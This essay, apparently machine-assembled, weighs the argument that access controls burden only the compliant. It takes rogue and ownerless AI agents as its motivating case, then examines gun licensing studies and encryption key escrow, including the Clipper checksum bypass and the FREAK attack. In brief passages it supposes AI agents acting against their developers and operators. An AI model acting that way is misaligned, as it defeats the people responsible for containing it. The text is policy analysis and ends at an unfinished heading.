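# Do Controls Against Rogue AI Bind Only Those Who Obey Them?

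## The argument and how to test it

The asymmetry argument holds that laws and technical controls restricting access to something dangerous are unjustified because they burden the people who comply far more than the adversaries they are meant to stop. The best-known version is the American slogan "When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns". Popik, in *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns*, traces it to December 1967, when a newspaper columnist in North Tonawanda, New York, mentioned a caller who asked where to buy a bumper sticker with the slogan. By July 1968 an advertisement in a Portland newspaper was listing the slogan among its arguments against further federal gun laws.

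The American programmer Philip Zimmermann applied the line to encryption, writing in *Why I Wrote PGP* that "if privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." He published PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, after a Senate bill had called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when legally authorized.

The reasoning is much older than either slogan. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria attacked laws against carrying weapons, arguing that they disarm only people who are not inclined to commit crimes. He likened such laws to depriving men of fire for fear of burns. According to Monticello, the museum at Thomas Jefferson's estate, Jefferson copied the passage into his legal commonplace book, and some people now attribute it to him.

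Opponents of AI licensing make the same case. When GPT-4 was still a leading model, AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* objected that malicious actors can ignore a licence requirement and train their models anyway. The dispute now extends to freely downloadable models. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* warned that new rules in Washington could restrict or ban them, on purpose or by accident.

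### The premises and the terms

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Adversaries can evade the control cheaply.
2. Compliant actors, the people and organisations that follow a rule once it is in force, bear its cost.
3. So the control costs much and achieves little, and nobody should impose it.

The two premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. "Much" and "little" must also be measured on the same scale, and the control must have no other benefit, such as preventing accidents among the people who comply. How easy a control is to evade is also a matter of degree. A control that adds a week's delay and some risk of arrest can be evaded, but it may still deter many people.

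In the essay on AI licensing, the cheap-evasion premise is that evasion gets cheaper every year. The essay notes that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It estimates that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of its day, took fewer than 400 specialised chips, two months and under $1 million to train. Any limit on a fixed level of capability therefore weakens with time, and maintaining it would require increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centres. AI as Normal Technology concedes that licensing might gain a few years. How much that matters depends on what defenders could do in that time, which the cheap-evasion premise does not settle.

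An illicit actor is a person, group or AI agent that ignores or evades a rule. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world against the wishes of both its developer and its operator. An ownerless agent is a rogue AI agent that no person or organisation operates, controls or answers for.

Every agent needs a model and compute. Compute is the hardware, mainly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, alter them and run the model on their own machines. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor and refuse requests. A guardrail is a safeguard that makes a model or its provider refuse certain requests. A customer check, or know-your-customer (KYC) duty, requires a seller to verify a customer's identity.

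An ownerless agent that runs an open-weight model on stolen computers looks like the clearest case of premise 1, because no provider can refuse its requests and no seller asks it for identification.

### Unequal burden, futility and perversity

People who use the slogan often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that compliant actors carry most of the burden. The second, futility, is that the control barely changes the harm adversaries do. The third, perversity, is that the control makes the harm worse.

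The names come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* sorted two centuries of objections to reform into perversity, futility and jeopardy. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988) had already sketched the scheme. The perversity thesis is that an attempt to push society in one direction moves it in the opposite one. The futility thesis is that the attempt changes nothing beneath the surface; in the book's phrase, quoted by the blog Waggish, reform fails to "make a dent". The jeopardy thesis is that a change, even if feasible and desirable in isolation, does too much harm, above all by endangering some earlier achievement such as individual liberty.

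The gun slogan can be read as more than one of these. *How to Strangle Democracy While Pretending to Engage in It* (2022) classes it as a perversity argument, taking it to mean that criminals would be freer to use their guns once lawful owners had none. It can just as easily be read as a futility claim that outlaws will have guns whatever the law says. Taken literally, it is close to a tautology, since a ban makes an outlaw of anyone who keeps a gun.

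Hirschman thought it difficult to argue both futility and perversity, because a measure with no effect can hardly have a strong effect in the wrong direction. He expected different critics to make the two arguments, but gun-control opponents have combined them. *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy* (Cook and Leitzel, 1996) quotes a 1994 magazine article in which Daniel Polsby claims, within a few sentences, that gun laws do not work, have perverse effects, and damage freedom and privacy.

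Polsby's claims are compatible because they can be about different people. A law might leave criminals' supply of guns untouched and still disarm their victims. In an essay that NRA-ILA (1999), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, put on its website, Polsby argues that this would do harm because armed people are unattractive targets and criminals grow warier when they know that many civilians carry weapons. The essay on AI licensing argues similarly that malicious developers ignore the licence, while the licence leaves the market to a few companies, so that thousands of applications depend on the same model and share its security flaws. Critics who argue this way need evidence that the control does harm as well as evidence that adversaries evade it.

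People who argue that controls are futile usually offer too little support for the claim. As Cook and Leitzel reconstruct the usual argument about guns, regulations apply only to the formal market and criminals get their guns through informal channels, so regulations cannot influence what criminals can get. The conclusion does not follow, because prices and supply in the informal market may depend on the formal one. A rule can therefore affect people it does not directly cover. Cook and Leitzel also dispute the premise that regulations apply only to the formal market, since police can disrupt informal sales directly.

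The objections can still be right, and Hirschman did not treat his labels as refutations. Looking back on the book in The American Prospect, he advised reformers to take all three objections seriously, because opponents are good at spotting the real dangers in a proposal. He added that we learn very little about how often a perverse reaction will occur by imagining it, and that even a real perverse effect often cancels only part of the benefit.

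### A formula for the test

Each of these claims bears on a different quantity, which a simple sum can keep apart:

**Net benefit = qMh + A − Nc − D**

- q is the share of the adversaries' harm that the control prevents.
- M is the number of adversaries, and h is the harm each of them does without the control.
- A is the harm by compliant actors that the control prevents.
- N is the number of compliant actors, and c is the cost to each, including lost time and privacy and a share of the public cost of enforcement.
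- D is the defensive capacity lost, valued as the extra harm that defenders would otherwise have stopped.

All the quantities have to cover the same period, say a year. By this measure, the control is worth having if the sum is positive and no cheaper control does better.

In an invented example, a control costs each of a million users $100, and without it 1,000 adversaries would each do $1 million of harm. The users lose $100 million in total, and the adversaries would do $1 billion of harm. If A and D are zero, the control breaks even when it prevents a tenth of that harm (q = 10%). At q = 15%, it comes out $50 million ahead. The control can therefore break even when about 99.9% of the people under it are innocent and nine-tenths of the harm continues.

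Small changes to the assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the invented example | Break-even q |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| Each user loses $10 instead of $100 | 1% |
| Each adversary does $100,000 of harm instead of $1 million | 100% |
| The control also prevents $50 million of harm by users (A) | 5% |
| The control also removes defences worth $50 million (D) | 15% |

The formula for net benefit does not include the ratio of burdens, which gives the asymmetry argument its name and most of its appeal. If each adversary spends e dollars on evading the control, the ratio is c to e. In the example, it is 100 to 1 if evasion costs $1 and 1 to 100 if evasion costs $10,000. The net benefit changes with e only if a higher cost leads some adversaries to give up or do less, which raises q.

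The ratio of innocent people to adversaries, N/M, does affect the break-even point. With A and D at zero, break-even q = (N/M) × (c/h). A thousand innocent people for every adversary raises the threshold a thousandfold, but c/h in the example is one in ten thousand, so break-even q is still only 10%. A critic who points out that nearly everyone under a control is innocent has shown that N/M is large, but the threshold also depends on c/h.

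The other claims do appear in the sum. Futility is the claim that q is close to zero, which settles the matter only if A is also smaller than the costs. Perversity is the claim that D is larger than qMh + A, so that total harm rises even before counting the cost to users. Jeopardy is the claim that c or D is very large, often because it includes a loss of liberty that is hard to measure.

Two things make q easy to misjudge. First, it is the share of harm a control prevents, which can differ greatly from the share of adversaries it stops. If a control stops nine adversaries in ten, but the tenth is responsible for 95% of the damage, q is 5% and the control in the example fails. This is probably a critic's strongest argument, since determined and capable adversaries are the most likely both to evade a rule and to do great harm. Second, an adversary who loses one tool may substitute another,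 and the control then prevents only the difference in harm between the two.

Cook and Leitzel made an estimate of this kind for handguns. They assumed at least 10,000 unjustified handgun homicides a year in the United States, valued a life at $1 million, and divided by some 60 million privately owned handguns, which gives about $167 of harm per handgun per year. They settled on $100 after allowing for attackers substituting other weapons. On their figures, an attack with a gun is about three times as likely to kill as the same attack without one, so roughly a third of the deaths would have happened anyway.

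On those numbers, a control that cost owners $10 per handgun per year would have to prevent about a tenth of the excess deaths to break even. Cook and Leitzel note that estimates of the value of a life ran from $1 million to more than $10 million. At $10 million, the threshold drops to about 1%. Their total also mixes Mh with A, because some of the killers had obeyed every gun law until they fired. Expected harm also varies among owners. Cook and Leitzel reckoned that it was small for a mature owner with a spotless record, so a control that distinguishes such owners from risky ones will cost less for the same effect.

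Some people will reject adding up gains and losses at all. If self-defence or private conversation is a right, a positive sum does not entitle a government to override it. This is a serious objection, but it does not depend on asymmetry, since it would apply equally to a law that disarmed every criminal. Those who accept the sum still face the problem Hirschman saw in all arguments of this type, which is that the goods on either side are very different and comparing them takes subjective judgement. The formula does not remove that judgement, but it does show which number two people disagree about.

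### Does the argument condemn every law?

One common reply to the slogan is that it proves too much. In *Slogan*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, Horn (2013) half remembered bumper stickers that applied the same logic to car theft and murder: if murder is outlawed, only outlaws will murder. Murderers do disobey the law against murder, but if disobedience by the people a law is meant to stop were reason enough to reject it, we would have to reject every criminal law.

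Defenders of the asymmetry argument can reasonably reply that the law against murder forbids the harm itself, so a person with no wish to kill gives up nothing by obeying it. In the formula, c is close to zero, apart from the taxes that pay for police and courts, so even a modest q is enough. A rule on possession or access forbids something that is harmless in most hands. Everyone who complies gives something up, and the rule's benefits have to outweigh that loss.

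Beccaria had already drawn the contrast when he asked whether people willing to break "the most sacred laws of humanity" would respect lesser ones that they can violate "with ease and impunity" (translation in Harper's Magazine, *Beccaria on Official Criminality*, 2008). The asymmetry argument is therefore best read as an objection to precautionary rules, which restrict possession or access before anyone has done harm.

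The narrower argument is still not a reason to reject precautionary rules as a class. Drivers must be licensed and sober and keep their cars in a safe condition, although most unlicensed or slightly drunk journeys would end without a crash. Cook and Leitzel compare gun controls with these rules and explain why punishment after the event is not enough in either case. Some offenders are never caught. A killer cannot pay compensation equal to a life, and prison may be a smaller loss to him than his crime was to others. Children, people with severe mental illness and people in a rage may not weigh the penalty at all. Opponents of gun control often propose harsher sentences instead, but these do little about the last two problems.

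The same reasoning extends to an ownerless agent. A court would have nobody to fine or imprison, so deterrence (discouraging an act by the threat of a penalty) would have little effect, and controls would have to rely mostly on denial (withholding what the act requires).

A rule can restrain people who do not respect it, contrary to another assumption in Beccaria's question. A man willing to break a law on buying weapons may still fail to buy one because the shopkeeper obeys it. Many precautionary rules work this way, through sellers, landlords and service providers who have a business to lose. Illicit actors who despise every rule can still depend on people who comply. How much they depend on them varies by technology and cannot be determined from the slogan.

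### Four questions for each case

Nobody has all the numbers the formula requires for any of the disputed controls. Four questions address the formula's most important terms.

1. *How costly is evasion?* The cost includes delay, skill and the risk of exposure as well as money. National Academies' *Interventions Aimed at Illegal Firearm Acquisition* describes gun-market policies in just these terms, as attempts to make a criminal's purchase more expensive, less convenient or legally riskier, and it warns that the sheer number of guns and of ways to get one makes this hard. What counts is the cost relative to the adversary's means and patience. Vital City's *The Case Against Futility* accepts that some dangerous people will overcome any barrier to getting a gun, but doubts that they are the norm. If they do most of the harm, of course, being rare is little comfort.

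2. *How much illicit supply leaks from lawful supply?* Leakage is the passage of goods or capabilities from lawful holders to illicit actors by theft, resale, diversion or escape. Vital City compares guns with beer: a teenager cannot buy it, but an adult can buy it for him, and illicit deals of this sort sit inside a much larger lawful trade. Where leakage is high, a duty on lawful holders can shrink the illicit supply even though no illicit actor obeys it. That holds for physical goods, which run out. With software, or with the parameters of an AI model, a single leaked copy may be enough for everyone.

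3. *Do compliant actors cause harm themselves?* Some supporters of gun control care mainly about suicides and accidental shootings, most of which have nothing to do with outlaws. The question is an awkward one for the asymmetry argument when it comes to AI. A rogue AI agent by definition acts against the wishes of its developer and its operator, and both may be careful, law-abiding companies. If a rule would have made them contain the agent, the harm it prevents belongs under A, and the ease with which criminals evade the rule is beside the point.

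4. *Does the control weaken defenders?* Zimmermann held that American restrictions on cryptography in the 1990s had left the country's own companies more exposed to foreign intelligence services and organised crime. If he was right, the restrictions had a cost that no count of inconvenienced users would pick up. The size of D depends on whether defenders need the same tools as attackers, and on whether a rule can let them keep those tools, through an exemption or a licence, without also letting in the people it exists to keep out.

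## Gun licences and background checks

Daniel Polsby's case against gun laws is strongest on where guns come from. Licences and background checks apply mainly to shop sales, and most shop customers will never shoot anyone. Criminals get their guns from friends, thieves and street dealers. Robbers therefore avoid the fee and the wait for approval that honest buyers face. If some honest buyers give up, robbers also meet fewer armed victims.

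Gun-rights advocates have good evidence for their claim about how criminals get guns. Athlon Outdoors' *Department of Justice Study Shows Most Criminals Don’t Get Guns Legally* uses a government survey of prisoners to conclude that most criminals steal their guns or buy them on the black market. Two California gun businesses submitted the same survey to a court in April 2026. Poway Weapons & Gear's *Plaintiffs’ Request for Judicial Notice* (2026) asks the judge to recognise it without further proof.

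### What armed prisoners told interviewers

Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, reported the survey for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Between January and October 2016, interviewers questioned 24,848 adults face to face in 364 state and federal prisons. About 70% of the eligible prisoners in the sample took part, and the bureau weighted their answers to represent prisoners nationally. Some 21% of prisoners, or an estimated 287,400 people, said they had a gun with them during the offence that put them in prison. Those who named a source gave these answers:

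| Source of the gun | Share of armed prisoners |
| --- | --- |
| The street or the underground market | 43.2% |
| A friend, relative or other individual, including gifts and loans | 25.3% |
| Other, such as a gun found at the scene or brought by someone else | 17.4% |
| A shop, pawn shop, flea market or gun show | 10.1% |
| Theft by the prisoner | 6.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some prisoners named several sources. Gun shows supplied only 0.8%. About 8% of armed prisoners had dealt with a licensed dealer at a retail source, and roughly one in 15 said the seller had run a background check. Stricter checks at the counter would have directly hindered very few of these prisoners.

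Prisoners may lie about where they got their guns, for example by answering "the street" to protect a cousin who sold them one. Between 10% and 14% of armed prisoners gave no usable answer about the source. The sample also leaves out offenders the police never caught and killers who then shot themselves. But these errors would have to be very large to turn 10% into a majority. The main problem for the asymmetry argument is that the survey does not show how the friends and street dealers got their guns.

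### From the factory to the street

Most of those guns were made lawfully and first sold by a licensed dealer. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* describes the federal check at that first sale. The dealer submits the buyer's application to the FBI, which normally answers within minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead. Federal law requires no check when the owner later sells the gun to another private person, although 21 states and the District of Columbia have extended handgun checks to most private sales.

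After the first sale, a gun can reach a criminal in several ways. In a straw purchase, someone with a clean record buys it for someone who would fail the check. An owner may resell it to a stranger without asking about their record. A burglar may steal it from the owner's home.

The survey records only the last handover of a gun. If a woman buys a pistol for her boyfriend, the survey lists his source as an individual. If he sells it to a man who then robs a shop, the survey lists the robber's source as the street. The figure for direct theft also leaves out some stolen guns, because the street category includes markets for stolen goods. The figures don't show how many of the street guns came from burglaries.

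Shops could therefore supply most criminals' guns through one or two intermediaries, even though few criminals buy from them directly. Rules on lawful owners can reduce the number of guns that reach criminals this way. A permit requirement should make straw buyers harder to recruit, because each must apply to an authority in their own name. A storage rule should leave burglars fewer guns to steal. If such rules reduce the supply, street dealers will have fewer guns to sell and can charge more, and some of their customers will go without.

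According to *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, crime guns in states with strict laws often come from states with looser ones, especially those nearby. Using data from 2000 to 2019, the study also linked permit requirements to fewer gun deaths, both within the states that had them and across state lines. A critic of gun controls can point out that residents of strict states bear the burden while guns keep arriving from neighbouring states. A supporter can answer that the neighbours' looser laws are the problem and that a national rule would work better.

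The effect on price is limited. Americans already own tens of millions of handguns, and a gun can last for decades, so a rule on new sales changes the illicit supply slowly. Even if the price doubles, a robber who makes a living with his gun may pay it and keep robbing. The best evidence on whether such rules save lives comes from states that changed their laws.

### Permits compared with checks alone

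A permit-to-purchase law requires people to get a licence from a public authority before buying a gun. A comprehensive background-check law extends point-of-sale checks to private sales but does not require a licence.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in Connecticut without the permit law it adopted in 1995, so they estimate it from states that did not change their law. They find the weighted mix of those states that best matches Connecticut's own record before the change, and the gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect of the law. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviews 17 studies that used this method.

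Suppose a mix of 60% state A and 40% state B closely matched Connecticut's gun homicide rate until 1995, and that A and B later had 5 and 3 gun homicides per 100,000 people. The synthetic Connecticut then has a rate of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. If the real Connecticut has a rate of 3, the estimated fall is 29%. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, researchers repeat the exercise on each comparison state as if it had passed the law. If many of those states show gaps just as large, the result is weak evidence that the law reduced gun homicides.

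Rudolph and colleagues (2015) applied the method to Connecticut, using 39 comparison states and data up to 2005. They estimated that the permit law cut firearm homicides by 40%. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020) followed the state to 2017 in *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide*. According to OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*, they estimated a 28% fall in firearm homicides and a 33% fall in firearm suicides.

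Missouri made the opposite change, repealing its permit law in 2007. McCourt's team estimated that firearm homicides rose by 47% and firearm suicides by 23.5% over the period to 2016. The two cases are more persuasive together than either alone, because opposite changes in the law were followed by opposite results.

Checks without permits have done worse. In 1991, California extended checks to private sales and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from having guns. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared California with a mix drawn from 32 other states, using data up to 2000, and found no significant change in firearm homicides or suicides. Indiana and Tennessee repealed their check laws in 1998, and Degli Esposti and colleagues report that researchers found no change there either. In Maryland, which introduced checks without permits in 1996, OrthoAtlanta reports a 17.5% rise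 in firearm homicides. In *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, Siegel (2024) compared 48 states and found lower firearm homicide rates where states required permits, but not where they had universal checks alone.

One possible explanation is that private sellers ignored the law. In *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies in Oregon and Washington*, Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute (2019) counted checks before and after both states extended them to private sales. If sellers had complied, the number of checks should have risen. It rose in Oregon but did not rise significantly in Washington. The asymmetry argument fits Washington well, since the rule relied on two private individuals to report their own deal. A careless seller can ignore a missing permit as easily as skip a check, so if permits do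 work better, that may be because they deter straw buyers.

Another possible explanation is poor records. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* notes that the early null results came from laws of the 1990s, when record-keeping was far less complete. A check against an incomplete list lets some prohibited buyers through. Even with good records, a check may stop too few people to change a state's totals. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of individuals often find benefits that do not appear in the population as a whole.

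### How far to trust the state studies

The estimates for permits rely heavily on Connecticut and Missouri. The research organisation RAND explains in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that studies of gun policy generally have little statistical power, because there are only 50 states to compare and outcomes such as homicide are rare.

The synthetic control method isolates the effect of one law only if no other gun law changes during the study. But Missouri lowered its minimum age for carrying a concealed weapon in 2011 and again in 2014, within the period McCourt's team examined. Connecticut made increasing use of a law that allows police to temporarily remove guns from people who threaten to harm themselves or others, which could account for part of the fall in suicides.

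The results also vary with the method. A simpler comparison of Connecticut with other states showed a smaller fall in firearm homicides. In an earlier study of suicides in Missouri, a second statistical technique did not reproduce the increase that the synthetic control had shown. Degli Esposti and colleagues add that one academic co-wrote seven of the 17 studies, so there has been little independent replication. They still call the evidence for licensing compelling.

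RAND is more cautious. In January, it published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of gun laws, which draws on 207 studies. RAND (2026) reported increased confidence that permit laws may reduce total and firearm homicides, but it still rates the evidence for this as only "limited", according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). RAND rates the evidence that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides as "moderate", which is a higher grade.

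RAND's grades measure the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size, so that ranking need not contradict the state studies. An effect can be large in two states even if the evidence for it is thin. RAND does not claim that research has proved permits superior to checks. Results from one state also may not carry over to another. Rosanna Smart, co-director of RAND's Gun Policy in America project, told The Trace (2024) that it was "really hard to say" what one type of gun law would do in a state that newly adopted it.

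Some gun-rights writers reject RAND's gun policy report entirely. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report as anti-gun as first four*, attributes the findings to money from the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold. He also writes that RAND paid for the project itself before 2018, which makes the funding a weak explanation for the first edition, published that year and in his view just as biased. In 2018, NRA-ILA cited RAND's work with approval. It stressed that the evidence for the most popular gun-control proposals was inconclusive, but accepted that background checks by dealers can reduce violent crime, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules on dealer sales are futile.

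A licence might be worth having even if its effect is smaller than the Connecticut estimates. RAND's *Gun Policy Expert-Opinion Tool* describes a typical licence that costs $100, lasts ten years and requires a background check and a safety course or test. For someone with one handgun, the fee is $10 a year, and on Cook and Leitzel's figures it would break even if the licence prevented about a tenth of the harm.

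If the course and paperwork also take ten hours of the owner's time, valued at $20 an hour, the cost rises to $30 a year and the break-even point to 30%. That is slightly above McCourt's estimate for firearm homicides in Connecticut and below Rudolph's. Valuing a life at $10 million instead of $1 million lowers the break-even point to 3%. Two people who accept the same study can disagree about the law because they put different values on a life or on the owner's time. Including suicides, which this calculation leaves out, would lower the threshold further.

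### Guns made at home

"Ghost guns" can bypass the lawful trade, contrary to the leakage argument's assumption that illicit guns start out as lawful ones. They are mostly kits sold online with all the parts of a gun and no serial number (OPB, *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation banning 'ghost guns'*, 2025). With one kit, called "Buy Build Shoot", a buyer can make a Glock-style pistol in about 20 minutes using common tools (The Washington Times, 2025). While the law treated such kits as parts rather than guns, buyers could skip the background check, and police who found a finished gun had no serial number to trace.

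The prisoner survey is little help here. Fewer than 1% of prisoners reported getting a gun online, but the published results have no separate category for home-built guns. The interviews also date from 2016, and police have recovered many more ghost guns in recent years.

In 2022, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) classed these kits as firearms under the Gun Control Act of 1968, which covers weapons that a person can readily convert into working guns. Sellers therefore need a federal licence and must put serial numbers on the guns, run background checks and record their sales, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Manufacturers challenged the rule in court, arguing that a collection of parts is not a gun, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in March 2025.

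The decision in Bondi v. VanDerStok was narrow. *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the manufacturers had claimed the rule was inconsistent with the act on its face. The majority could reject that claim by finding only that the act covers some of the products the rule regulates. *Supreme Court Decides VanDerStok* (Halbrook, 2025) stresses that the Court gave no opinion on specific items, and *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* (Howe) notes that challenges over particular guns remain possible. Kits that take special tools or expertise to assemble may fall outside the rule.

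The rule can work because somebody still sells the kit. It gives that seller the duties of a gun shop, and the seller is a business with something to lose if it ignores them. A person who makes the main parts at home may never deal with such a business. *Garland v. VanDerStok* (Langholz, 2025) lists 3D printing among the advances that made it easier for companies to produce kits, and individuals can own 3D printers too.

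For now, making a gun at home without a kit takes equipment, patience and some skill, and the maker has to repeat the work for every gun. It suits a hobbyist or an organised trafficker better than someone who wants a pistol immediately. As home production gets cheaper and easier, though, rules on sellers will prevent less of the harm that criminals do, while honest buyers will bear the same burden as before. The asymmetry argument about guns would then be much stronger.

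### How guns answer the four questions

American gun laws are easy to evade for anyone with the right acquaintances. But most armed offenders do not acquire a gun with a particular crime in mind. Only 19% of state prisoners who had a gun during their offence told interviewers that they got it because they planned to use it in that offence. The others already had one for another reason or came across one at the time. A modest obstacle months or years earlier might have kept some of them unarmed, but it would do much less to stop someone planning a murder.

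Guns are close to the best case for controlling leakage, because the illegal market draws on the legal supply and a thief cannot copy a stolen pistol.

People who have broken no gun law also do much of the harm. Gun injuries killed 48,830 Americans in 2021, and about 26,000 of those deaths (54%) were suicides. RAND found that 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states is associated with household gun ownership. Lawful purchases also matter for homicide. By Alper and Glaze's figures, about 14% of prisoners who had a gun during a homicide got it from a retail source, compared with about 4% of those who had one during a robbery. If the Connecticut estimate for suicide is even roughly right, most of that benefit belongs under A, where the asymmetry argument has no force.

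The effect on defenders is the hardest to judge. Everyone who qualifies for a licence can still have a gun, but someone whose former partner is making threats may not be able to wait for one. If armed citizens deter criminals, as Polsby believes, easier concealed carry should reduce violence. Napoletano reports that RAND gives its highest grade to evidence that it increases homicides, but also finds major gaps in the research on defensive gun use. Licensing probably harms defenders only a little. A ban could harm them much more, because it would take guns from many more peaceful people.

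## Weakened encryption and access for police

Unlike a gun, encryption is published mathematics that anyone can turn into a program and give away, so rules cannot cut off the supply. They can only change what ordinary products do, which helps the police only if criminals keep using those products.

An encrypted message looks like random characters to anyone who lacks the key, a long secret number that turns it back into text. With ordinary email, the provider can usually read its customers' messages and hand them to police who bring a warrant. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys on the devices of the people talking, so the company carrying the message has nothing readable to hand over, though it may know who wrote to whom and when. Police who seize and unlock one of those devices can still read everything on it.

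Exceptional access is any arrangement that lets the authorities read data that otherwise only the users could read. In the oldest version, key escrow, someone other than the users keeps a copy of the key for police to use under a warrant.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip called Clipper for telephones and similar equipment. As the American cryptographer Matt Blaze describes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the chip started every conversation by sending a copy of that conversation's key, encrypted under a key known to the government. Officials called this copy the Law Enforcement Access Field. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the key that unlocked it, so neither could listen in alone.

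The receiving chip would not work if the access field was missing or malformed, but it checked the field with only a 16-bit checksum, which a random string passes about once in 65,536 attempts. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a computer could try random strings until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the hardware tested. That delay is too long for a phone call but matters less for an email. The two users could then use the government's own strong cipher, which outsiders still could not break, while police who recorded their messages got an access field that unlocked nothing.

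The US standards agency that had adopted the scheme replied that Clipper met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps, and that private buyers were free to ignore it (NIST, 1994). This freedom was a bigger weakness than the checksum, since a drug dealer who distrusted Clipper could buy something else. Few private customers wanted a phone with a government key in it, and by 1996 the plan was effectively over. Its failure is good evidence against voluntary escrow, but weaker evidence about a rule that changes a product hundreds of millions of people already use.

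### Why cryptographers expected criminals to switch

Zimmermann's PGP was already available as an alternative to Clipper. After it spread abroad, federal investigators spent three years examining whether he had broken the export rules, according to the biographical page *Philip Zimmermann*. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's entire source code as a book. The export rules covered software on a disk but not a printed book, so a reader overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Code can't be recalled once it has spread, and neither can the released parameters of an AI model.

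In the part of his essay that Living Internet's *Pretty Good Privacy (PGP)* reproduces, he also wrote that intelligence agencies, oil companies and the big arms and drug traffickers already had good cryptography, while ordinary people and grassroots political groups mostly did not. On this view, a restriction would hurt ordinary people and grassroots groups without taking cryptography away from the traffickers.

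*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) measured how easily someone could avoid an American rule. It found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign products in 1999, and very few of those reappeared in the new survey. Many foreign products were still available after 17 years, even though suppliers had come and gone. In Schneier on Security's *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries*, Bruce Schneier concluded that criminals and terrorists would switch to foreign products, and that the people most affected would be innocent users who "don't know enough to use non-backdoored alternatives."

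The survey shows that alternatives exist. Schneier's conclusion also depends on criminals being better than other people at finding them and at telling the good ones from the bad, which a count of products cannot show.

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by fifteen specialists including Blaze and Schneier, argued that exceptional access would endanger everyone who used the altered products, whether or not criminals switched to others. Modern systems throw away each conversation's key after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages, and an access rule would reverse this practice. It would also make software more complex, and complexity creates flaws that are hard to detect. Whoever held the access keys would become a target worth years of a foreign intelligence agency's effort.

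The last danger can outweigh the rest even if a breach is unlikely, because a single theft exposes everyone at once. Suppose 50 million people depend on one escrow system, a breach would cost them $200 each, and the chance of a breach in any year is 2%. The expected loss is 50 million × $200 × 0.02, or $200 million a year, and it belongs under D, the defensive capacity lost. The 2% is invented. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a breach, and much of the dispute between cryptographers and police is about how high it is.

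### What earlier access rules cost their users

In the 1990s, the United States let companies export software freely only if its encryption was weak, which for web browsers meant public keys of no more than 512 bits. Websites supported these "export-grade" modes so that foreign browsers could connect to them. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but much software kept the old modes.

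In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited export-grade encryption. An attacker placed between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening request to ask for this encryption. A vulnerable site answered with a 512-bit key, which several popular browsers accepted because of a bug. Cracking such a key took some hours and about $100 of rented computing. Scans by the University of Michigan found that roughly 37% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. Logjam, which another team announced that May, used a similar trick against a different method of agreeing keys and affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

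The rule was aimed at foreign governments and criminals, who could download strong encryption the whole time. The people at risk in 2015 included Americans whose encryption the rule was never meant to weaken. The lesson is limited because researchers seem to have found both flaws before criminals did, and because a cipher that anyone can crack is cruder than an escrow key that only its holder can use. The duration of the damage is still relevant, since the weak modes outlived the policy by 15 years.

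The hacking of American phone companies is closer to what *Keys Under Doormats* predicted. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires carriers to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into systems that carriers used for these wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the next month that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied some information about court-ordered surveillance, and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. A list of wiretaps may show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has found.

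The Salt Typhoon hackers got in through ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, not because of the wiretap law, and they could have stolen call records from a network with no wiretap system. But the law ensured that there was a wiretap system for them to find. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. A rule requiring messaging apps to give police access would have weakened the encryption that the government was recommending to its most exposed people.

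### The criminals who bought bad encryption

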